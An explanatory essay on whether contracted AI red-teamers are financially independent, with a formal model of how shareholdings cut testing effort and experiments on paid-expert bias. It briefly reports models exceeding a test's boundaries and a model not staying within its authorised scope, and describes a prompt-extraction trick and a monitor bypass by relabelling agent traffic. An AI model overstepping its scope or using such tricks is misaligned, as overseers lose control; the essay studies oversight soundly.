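# Financial Independence of Contracted AI Red-Teamers

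## Who red-teams AI models and on what terms

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find harmful behaviour or ways around its safeguards. The companies that build AI models, called developers here, red-team their own models before release and also hire outsiders, known as contracted red-teamers, to do it. A serious finding can delay or change a release, which costs the developer money. It also costs the red-teamer money if she owns shares in the developer or earns more when the model ships. A financially independent red-teamer has no such stake in what she finds.

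A bakery might instruct its website chatbot never to reveal the staff discount code. A benchmark would test this with a fixed list of, say, 200 prompts asking for the code, and anyone who ran the list and counted the refusals would get roughly the same score. A red-teamer instead chooses each attempt after seeing the last one fail, and decides when to stop. She might ask for the code and be refused, claim to be the manager and be refused again, then ask the chatbot to translate its instructions into French and find the code in the second line of the reply. If she had stopped after two attempts, she could have truthfully reported that the chatbot kept the code secret.

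Developers publish the results of both fixed tests and open-ended attacks in system cards, which describe a model's testing at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its refusals) and the outcome of open-ended attacks by outside organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains the trade-off between depth and coverage in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025. Its experts either take a model through the steps of a set scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This goes deeper than automated testing, but it takes so much human effort that the institute covers fewer areas this way. It also usually tests each scenario only once, so there are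 no results from a second tester that could reveal a half-hearted first attempt.

### The testers

Individual experts work on short contracts, often because they know a language or a science that the developer's staff do not. According to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before launching GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. Developers also reach less specialised workers through data-work platforms. Anthropic uses such platforms for adversarial testing and other tasks, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

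Commercial firms sell testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is the firm's own account of one such job, in which the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. That job tested the model's capabilities, and red-teaming is one of several methods that evaluators use. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio do similar work and have no shareholders, but they still need funding. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use public money and can draw on national-security expertise. Several of these groups may test the same model. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists its network of individual red-teamers, third-party organisations and both governments' institutes.

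The developer's own red-teamers usually receive part of their pay in equity (shares, options or unvested grants), so their wealth rises and falls with the company's. They can also have more access than outsiders. While attacking Astra, OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which its public interfaces expose. A developer that hires outsiders gives up some of that insight and hopes to get a judgment from people whose savings do not depend on the launch, although outsiders can own the company's shares too.

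### What developers want from outsiders

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives three reasons for commissioning outside assessments. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by re-running its tests or reviewing the reasoning from the results to a safety claim. Robustness means testing the same claims by other methods, including red-teaming, which the Forum calls adversarial testing. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer's team lacks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also opens with the wish for more evidence behind developers' claims.

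The Frontier Model Forum stresses independence, but mostly of method, meaning that the outsider brings a fresh approach and questions the developer's assumptions. It sets no rules on testers' pay or shareholdings, and it presents its document as a description of members' practice rather than a standard. A red-teamer with an original method can still hold options in the company, so independence of method does not guarantee financial independence. This matters little when the outsider supplements the developer's team and works as an extension of it, but a good deal once the developer cites the outsider's result as evidence that the model is safe.

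### An engagement from start to finish

OpenAI has published enough about its testing contracts and Astra for a reader to follow most of a red-teaming job. The contract excerpts, from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), are illustrative, and the contracts for Astra may differ.

The developer first decides whether to do any red-teaming at all. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical and biological risks for Claude Opus 5, reasoning that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5. If there is red-teaming, the developer then picks the testers and the target. For Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations, which its account of the work does not name. It asked them to look for jailbreaks that unlock behaviour its policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task. OpenAI presents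 its longstanding relationships with these organisations as an advantage, since testers who return for several launches learn its policies and refine their attacks, but the relationships also bring the organisations repeat business. Government institutes have more say in choosing what to test, and the AI Security Institute considers the choice of risks part of what makes an outside evaluation legitimate.

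The developer also controls access. The four organisations had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, through a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had stopped an attack. They could see more than a customer but less than OpenAI's staff. The AI Security Institute asks for more: a version of the model that answers every request, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. Developers have reason to be careful with such versions. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test, and some of its cyber evaluations deliberately run with lowered safeguards.

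The tester first signs a confidentiality agreement. Under the excerpts OpenAI published, the tester's work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester may publish research from it only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work after such a review. However, the publication clause is broader than that description, because it does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval.

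The red-teamer has control only during the testing itself, deciding what to try and when to give up within the time available. That time is often short. The AI Security Institute expects a job with full expert red-teaming to take several weeks and warns that evaluators often work with a release imminent, so it designs and approves its tests before the model arrives. Even so, its results in the Astra card (on how well overseers can monitor the model, a separate exercise from the jailbreak testing) carry the caveat that limited time restricted the depth of the analysis. Testing can also go in rounds. According to OpenAI, the institute attacked the company's prototypes between May and August 2025, the company strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. A final round with no findings may therefore follow several rounds with many.

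OpenAI then takes over again to grade the severity of each jailbreak. It first assesses how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocks, then how much worse the model performs under it. An attack is less dangerous if it leaves the model too impaired to write working code. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measures this loss of performance with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria. This way of grading seems sensible, but OpenAI sets the bar, and that finding would still hold if the organisations had found weaknesses below it.

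Testers give OpenAI records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix what they found, and OpenAI writes the public summary. OpenAI also decides whether to release the model. For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership determined that they were sufficient for launch.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is a test report that records no serious flaw. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tester was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose that before testing there is an even chance that a model's safeguards have a serious hole. If a tester who would catch such a hole nine times in ten files a clean report, the chance that the hole exists falls to about 9%. If the tester would catch it only two times in ten, the chance falls to about 44%, which is hardly a change. In general, with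 a prior chance $q$ of a flaw and a chance $p$ that the tester finds it if it exists, and leaving false alarms aside, the chance that remains after a clean report is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}$$

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill, creativity and thoroughness, and that even expert teams may miss things. A developer can check a tester's skill in advance from their record. Thoroughness is harder to check in advance because it depends on how the tester carries out the particular test. A financial stake in a clean result would harm the test by making the tester less thorough.

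OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming as part of its own effort on Astra, counting only the computation by the model under attack. It does not report hours, number of attempts or head count for the four outside organisations. OpenAI presumably has a fair idea of how hard they tried, since they worked through its interface, but readers of the card do not. OpenAI's internal search for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. These jailbreaks show that there were vulnerabilities to find at some point, but they do not prove that the outside testers were slack. The internal team had far better access, and OpenAI does not say whether its own finds would have met the severity criteria it applied to the outside testers' finds.

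### Conflicts of interest and their disclosure

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence, or reasonably appear to influence, a tester's judgment. The definition covers both actual independence and the appearance of independence, and a tester can have one without the other. Actual independence concerns how the tester works, such as whether the red-teamer would still have made her third attempt on the chatbot if she had owned a share of the bakery. The appearance of independence concerns whether a sensible outsider who knew about the share would have reason to doubt her. Some people would try just as hard against their own financial interest and so are independent in fact, but nobody else can verify it. Others own nothing and look independent but privately hope for a job at the company. The AI Security Institute refers to both when it writes that third-party testing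 supports public confidence by removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases".

A tester's apparent independence matters as well as their actual independence, because the public can judge the work only from the report and what it can learn about the tester's circumstances. If the public can't see how much effort the tester made, those circumstances are a large part of its evidence. Appearances may matter less to the developer, who may know the tester well, since an honest tester finds the same flaws with or without shares in the company.

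Recent system cards contain little information about red-teamers' financial independence. OpenAI mentions neither fees nor financial interests in its account of the four organisations that attacked Astra. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic commits to working only with data-work platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" for crowd workers. This is a worthwhile labour standard, but fairly paid workers can still earn more for one result than another. In the card's paragraph on external testing, Anthropic says it ran most evaluations in-house and thanks the outside testers, but does not mention their pay or financial holdings.

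The clearest public statement on pay is outside the system cards, in a November 2025 document from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as money or as credit for using its models, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. But the document uses "third party assessments" to mean independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods and probing by subject experts. It lists structured red-teaming separately, so it is unclear whether the promise covers red-teamers. The statement also does not mention shares that assessors may hold. Contract excerpts in the same document make the terms of the agreement confidential, so a red-teamer who signed such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to publish her fee.

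## How a financial stake lowers the chance of finding a flaw

A red-teamer who owns shares in the developer can make a clean report more likely without hiding anything she finds. During a test she makes many small decisions about what to try, when to stop and how to classify the result. Most of these have no single right answer, so she can repeatedly choose the option that favours the developer and still defend each choice.

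### Where bias can enter a test

A financial stake can begin to bias a red-teamer's work when she chooses which attacks to try. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws. The systems monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitors entirely. Someone who sent every attack through the usual channel could have worked hard for three weeks without finding this flaw. A red-teamer who would prefer to find nothing can likewise look busy by logging many attacks that the developer has probably already patched.

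She can do this without intending to. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes a perception experiment in which people sampled more information about the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident in it. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. The bias came from an earlier choice, not from owning shares, but the result suggests that a fixed test plan would remove some of the danger. It would also take away much of her freedom to follow up whatever looks odd, which is the reason for hiring a red-teamer. Selective searching can also affect her confidence. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought out pleasant information formed rosier beliefs and held them more confidently than beliefs based on more accurate information.

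The number of hours matters because testers who keep looking usually find a flaw. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute had tested. In some areas they are taking longer to find. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A tester who spends a week on each system may therefore find a flaw in one model and nothing in the next, even though the second can still be broken.

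A red-teamer's total hours often depend on repeated decisions about whether to continue. When two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six. OpenAI had agreed to two more visits so that they could resolve questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Evaluators who were satisfied with the first version would not have needed the extra days.

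Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, isolated this decision to stop. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged, whenever they felt ready, whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each had "invested" in one kind and received a bonus if the factory was that kind, whatever they answered, so only accuracy could improve their pay. They still needed to see fewer items to settle on the answer they wanted than on the other one. They mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time, and a second group of 92 people showed the same pattern. The difference is modest, and guessing factories is very different from red-teaming.

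When an attack partly works, someone has to judge how serious it is. Suppose the bakery's chatbot refuses to give the staff discount code but reveals that it begins with RYE. OpenAI graded the jailbreaks in the Astra tests itself, but a tester first decides whether a partial result like this is worth submitting. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask whether they can believe something they want to believe, and whether they must believe something they don't. A tester with shares may rerun an alarming result five times, looking for a fault in her own setup, yet accept a refusal after one try.

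A tester can understate a finding without writing anything false. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives two results from a test of whether the model would help someone evade biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout. An early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused, which suggests the model itself would have offered little protection if the filters had failed. SecureBio called the weakness in the model's own safeguards its most consequential finding. A tester who wanted the launch to go smoothly could have opened with the reassuring result and put the other in an appendix.

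The same job shows why timing matters. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. After it reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on the 17th. If SecureBio had first reported the problem in its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to choose between a rushed fix and a delay. Developers also influence timing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off assessment when it expects a favourable result, which would make clean reports more common even among testers with no stake.

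### Deliberate slackness and unnoticed bias

A financial stake can lead a red-teamer to stop testing too early, whether or not she means to. She may compare her fee with her shareholding and decide to go home at lunchtime. Or she may work late and believe she has been thorough, but still stop too early because the result looked right to her. Her report may be equally unreliable in both cases, but she would recognise that she had done something wrong only in the first.

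Moore and Loewenstein offer an explanation for the second case. They distinguish automatic mental processes, which are fast, effortless and inaccessible to introspection, from controlled ones, which are slow and effortful. They argue that self-interest tends to work automatically, while professional duty usually needs deliberate thought. People can therefore try to follow their profession's ethics and still favour themselves. Deliberate thought also weakens when people have a lot to keep in mind. In one experiment they cite, people who were memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people who were memorising two digits. A red-teamer close to a launch date also has a lot to keep in mind, which may leave less capacity for the deliberate thought that professional duty needs.

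Moore and Loewenstein add that an auditor considering a negative report knows the client's managers and employees, whom it would hurt, while the investors it would protect are mostly strangers. A red-teamer who meets the developer's staff every week is in much the same position, since they know the staff but few of the model's future users. Lapses also tend to begin with small, ambiguous decisions, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

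Much of this argument comes from laboratory work on other kinds of choice. Related work on auditors supports it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the process that leaves professionals unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that biased public statements carried over into private judgments even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. There is less evidence on AI testers, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgments as a subject for research.

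Penalties target deliberate slackness, and Moore and Loewenstein doubt that they work well even there, because most lapses go undetected and a distant, uncertain punishment has less influence than an immediate reward. A tester who doesn't notice her own bias has no reason to think the penalty applies to her. Removing the stake addresses both deliberate slackness and unnoticed bias, and Moore and Loewenstein recommend eliminating conflicts of interest wherever possible as the first remedy.

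### An illustration with numbers

Deliberate slackness is the easier of the two to put into a formula. The following model is an illustration, and its figures are invented.

Suppose that a serious flaw exists with probability $q$. If it exists, a tester who works for $e$ hours finds it with probability $1-\exp(-ke)$, where a larger $k$ means an easier flaw. Finding it gains her $b$, which could include a bounty, a better reputation or simply satisfaction. It also costs her $L$, because her shares fall. Each hour costs her $c$ in time she could have spent on something else. A flat fee makes no difference to her choice, since she receives it either way. Her expected gain from the search is

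$$U(e)=q\,(1-\exp(-ke))(b-L)-ce$$

An extra hour brings in about $qk(b-L)\exp(-ke)$ and costs $c$. The return falls as the hours add up, so she does best to continue until the two are equal:

$$e^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{qk(b-L)}{c}\right)$$

If $qk(b-L)$ is no more than $c$, even the first hour is not worth her while, and the best effort is zero.

Suppose $q$ is 0.4 and $k$ is 0.02, so that an existing flaw takes 50 hours to find on average. Suppose also that $b$ is \$50,000, $c$ is \$100, and the shares lose 5% of their value after a finding. A tester with no shares expects her first hour to bring in \$400, four times its cost, and works for about 69 hours. A tester with \$500,000 in shares would lose \$25,000 by finding the flaw, which halves her potential gain, so she stops after about 35 hours. With \$750,000 in shares, she would lose \$37,500. Her first hour would then bring in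 only the \$100 it costs, so she does not start.

| Shares held | Fall in price after a finding | Tester's loss | Hours worked | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | \$0 | 69 | 75% | 14% |
| \$500,000 | 5% | \$25,000 | 35 | 50% | 25% |
| \$750,000 | 5% | \$37,500 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| \$500,000 | 0.1% | \$500 | 69 | 75% | 14% |

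The last column comes from the earlier formula for a clean report, which applies Bayes' rule, and counting gives the same answers. Of 100 AI models tested under these conditions, 40 have a flaw. The tester without shares finds 30 of the flaws and files 70 clean reports, of which 10 (14%) are wrong. The tester with \$500,000 finds 20 and files 80 clean reports, of which 20 (25%) are wrong. The tester with \$750,000 finds none and files 100 clean reports, of which 40 are wrong. Her readers learn nothing from a clean report, because 40% of the models had a flaw to begin with.

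All of these clean reports could use the same words. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that evaluators be free to return "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot obtain a pass by withholding information. That finding would also be accurate for a test that nobody ran, but a tester who was deliberately slack would be unlikely to report it.

In the model, the tester fixes her hours in advance and works all of them. It would be more realistic for her to stop when she found the flaw, and to grow less hopeful the longer she searched without finding it. With the same figures, she would then be prepared to search for about 90 hours with no shares, 49 hours with \$500,000 in shares and still none with \$750,000. These hours differ from the model's, but a larger stake still reduces how long she is prepared to search.

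### When one finding barely moves the price

The weak point in the example is the assumed 5% fall in the developer's value. If the developer were worth \$1 trillion, a single test result would have to reduce its value by \$50 billion. With a fall of 0.1%, the tester with \$500,000 in shares loses only \$500 by finding the flaw, and she works about half an hour less than a tester with no shares. She would need \$25 million in shares for a fall of that size to cut her effort to 35 hours.

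How far the share price falls depends on how the developer responds to the finding. In SecureBio's case, OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model within three weeks of hearing about the problem, so a shareholder probably lost little or nothing. By contrast, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026 after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A finding like that could plausibly cause shareholders significant losses. A stake would therefore discourage testers most from looking for the flaws that matter most, and a tester who understood this could concentrate on problems that are easy to patch.

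Shares could even make a tester work harder. Suppose a flaw she misses has a 30% chance of coming to light after release, and the shares would then fall by 20%. Missing it costs her 6% of her holding on average, while finding it now costs her 5%. With \$500,000 in shares, she is \$5,000 better off if she finds it, and her optimal effort rises from 69 to 74 hours. This is a serious objection to treating every shareholder as a reluctant tester, but it applies only if she expects to hold the shares until the later fall and gives that distant, uncertain loss its full weight. Moore and Loewenstein's point about punishments suggests that people often don't give such losses their full weight.

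A financial stake can bias a tester without her noticing even if finding a flaw would barely change the share price, because this bias does not depend on calculating profit. Participants in the factory experiment deceived themselves although they could not earn anything by it. In the model, such a bias might appear as a mistaken belief about $q$. A tester whose shares hardly matter, but who believes the chance of a flaw is 20% when it is 40%, also stops after 35 hours, and her clean report also leaves a 25% chance of a flaw. It is unknown whether a \$500 interest would distort anyone's beliefs that much. Gesiarz and colleagues did not tell their participants how large the bonuses were, so their results cannot show how the bias changes with the size of the stake.

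The loss of outside trust also remains, because readers of a report usually know neither the tester's holdings nor how the share price would react. Suppose a reader starts with a 40% estimate that there is a flaw. The reader thinks the tester is equally likely to own no shares and have a 75% chance of finding an existing flaw, or to own \$750,000 in shares and not have looked. After a clean report, this reader's estimate falls to 29%. If the tester in fact owns no shares and worked her 69 hours, it should fall to 14%. Her work therefore lowers the reader's estimate by about 11 percentage points instead of about 26, because she couldn't prove her independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about auditors, whose reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments, and recommends that they have no direct financial stake in the companies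 they assess. Where the price effect is tiny, publishing the size of the holding might restore much of the trust without a ban, if readers agree about the price effect.

### What a minimum number of hours changes

A developer or other client can also write a minimum number of hours into the contract. In the model, each tester then works the minimum or her own preferred hours, whichever is greater. A minimum of 40 hours leaves the tester without shares at 69 hours but raises both shareholders to 40. The shareholders then find an existing flaw 55% of the time, and after a clean report from either, there is a 23% chance that a flaw remains. With a minimum of 70 hours, all three testers work 70 hours and find an existing flaw 75% of the time, and the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is 14%.

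This result assumes that the hours are equally productive. If the shareholder attacks at half the pace for her 70 hours, her chance of finding the flaw drops to 50%, and the chance that it remains rises back to 25%. She might do this deliberately or because she overrates the unpromising attacks.

More time may not correct a bias toward the welcome conclusion. Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model to their data in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. They found that the welcome conclusion started slightly closer to its threshold and that welcome evidence counted for more. Further evidence can overcome the head start, but it won't reliably correct the extra weight, which applies to each new item and may make the bias grow.

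A minimum number of hours that suits one AI model may also be far too low for the next. If a flaw became 40 times harder to find, as the AI Security Institute reported for biological jailbreaks, 70 hours of testing would find it only about 3% of the time, and there would still be a 39% chance of a flaw after a clean report. None of the testers in the example would then choose to work beyond the minimum, with or without shares, because the reward would no longer cover their time. Charnock and colleagues describe an alternative, ending an assessment when the evaluators have completed a specified set of tests or have enough evidence to answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. The amount of work would then depend on how difficult the job is, although the developer and the evaluators may disagree about when the assessment has reached that point.

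Requiring a tester to work a set number of hours helps least when she would lose more from reporting a flaw than she would be rewarded for it. If the report lowers the share price by 5%, this happens once she holds more than \$1 million in shares. She may work every hour the contract requires, find the flaw, and still be better off not reporting it. To detect this, the client would need a record of her attempts that she could not edit.

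## Experiments on paid experts' judgment

The last example used invented figures for the tester's hours and shares, but researchers have measured how financial and professional ties affect other paid experts, including pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and accountants. None of the experiments described here involved AI red-teamers or gave an expert shares in the company under review. The experiments are still useful because the researchers varied who hired the experts or how they earned their fee, and compared their conclusions.

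### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as an AI developer often chooses and pays its red-teamers. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw its certificate for false reports, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, then about \$480, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

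The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, during 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, so that plants could not seek out lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

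Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old system. The colleges did not send these results to the regulator, and nobody's pay depended on them, so they show what auditors did when they expected no check. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, but 59% of the checks found levels above it. Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, which would pass without looking unusual.

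| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating evidently continued, since auditors under the new system still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the checks found.

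Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules, which suggests that the difference was not due to more honest firms signing up for the new system. It is also unlikely that auditors became more honest simply because they were better off, since a firm could have used its extra income for its work at both sets of plants.

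Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. The size of the average difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

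### Why Gujarat cannot show the effect of pay alone

Duflo and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from pay, because every plant under the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Pay itself also changed in several ways: who paid the auditor, how much, whether the plant could influence the amount and, from the second year, whether accuracy earned a bonus.

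The parts also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors on a flat fee would still have wanted a reputation for leniency to get the next job. Without the checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented readings as before, or taken a side payment from the plant. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, less than the roughly 26,000 that the researchers estimated proper measurement added to an auditor's costs. They also cite a study of hospital procurement in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

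There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus made reports more accurate. Pollution figures in audits under the new system had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, the figures jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But because this is a comparison over time, anything else that changed for those auditors at the new year could have caused the jump. There is weaker evidence that the checks themselves improved accuracy, as auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system.

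The experiment covered two years in one state. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, but correcting for this did not much change the finding on false compliance. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade if the checkers eventually colluded with the auditors.

### Experts who believe they work for one side

A Gujarat auditor who reported honestly under the old system could lose the client. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie et al., 2013) tested a milder pressure on experts, simply believing that one side in a legal case had hired them. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders and deceived them about who had requested the assessment.

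The researchers deceived the experts about the job. According to UVA Health, the experts attended two days of real training and in exchange agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of files. When they returned weeks later, the researchers gave all of them the same four files. Each expert met a real lawyer, after which half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence.

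The experts scored every offender with two standard instruments: the PCL-R, on which a clinician uses a good deal of judgment to rate psychopathic traits, and the less subjective Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending from statistical data. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the same offender about three points higher than the defence's experts did on the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairings. The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* also describes the bias as much stronger on the more subjective instrument.

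Because the researchers assigned the experts to sides at random, the experts' earlier opinions cannot explain the gap. In studies of real trials, scores also tend to favour the side that hired the expert, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these studies cannot explain the partiality they find. Lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. A developer could similarly invite back the red-teamers who find least.

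The experiment had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the prosecution's experts, the defence's or both moved away from the scores they would otherwise have given. It also compared experts by side, not by fee. The experts may have felt part of a team, absorbed the lawyer's view of the case or hoped for more work, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which of these influenced them.

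The experts do not seem to have recognised the problem in themselves. After the study, the researchers sent participants their scores so they could compare them with others'. According to Pacific Standard, Murrie found that public employees thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, while older experts blamed younger ones and newcomers blamed the experienced. This is Murrie's anecdote, not a measured result, but it fits the idea that people can be biased without noticing.

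### A weaker result in Germany

A later experiment found much less bias. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible, after reading a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Among those who used the usual assessment method, the average rating out of 100 was 22 for the defence's experts, 24 for the court's and 28 for the victim's side. These averages fell in the expected order, but across the whole study the side had no statistically significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.06).

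The side participants worked for did affect which evidence they called most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's choices from −1, if everything favoured the defence, to +1, if everything favoured the victim's side. The defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than the experts for the victim's side, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). It may not reflect loyalty, because the letters from the two opposing parties gave only their own side's arguments, so participants had read different things before they opened the file.

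The setting was also less realistic than Murrie's. Participants spent about half an hour online for a voucher worth €5 or €7, and more than half were still enrolled at a university. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 people, so they could easily have missed a small effect. They also cite mixed results from earlier attempts to produce the bias with similar letters. Sauerland and colleagues produced it, but Arbiyah and colleagues used the same materials and did not. Hiring an expert for one side therefore does not reliably bias the final opinion, at least in short exercises with people who have little at stake.

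Half of the German participants also tried a possible remedy. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each rival explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. This had no significant effect on their ratings or choice of evidence. The result gives little reason to expect a structured method to make up for a conflict of interest, though a checklist might still help a red-teamer test for more problems.

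### Paying for an accurate answer

The 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues tested whether a reward for accuracy would stop experts from slanting their conclusions, as it should if they did so on purpose. A first study had established whether working auditors showed any bias at all.

That study used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors in the company group accepted the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group. The difference is small, but it appeared among people who were alert to the risk of bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the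 accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company when it was the client, but this result is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues report the difference as not significant (p = 0.081), but the test statistic they print beside it corresponds to a p of about 0.046, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

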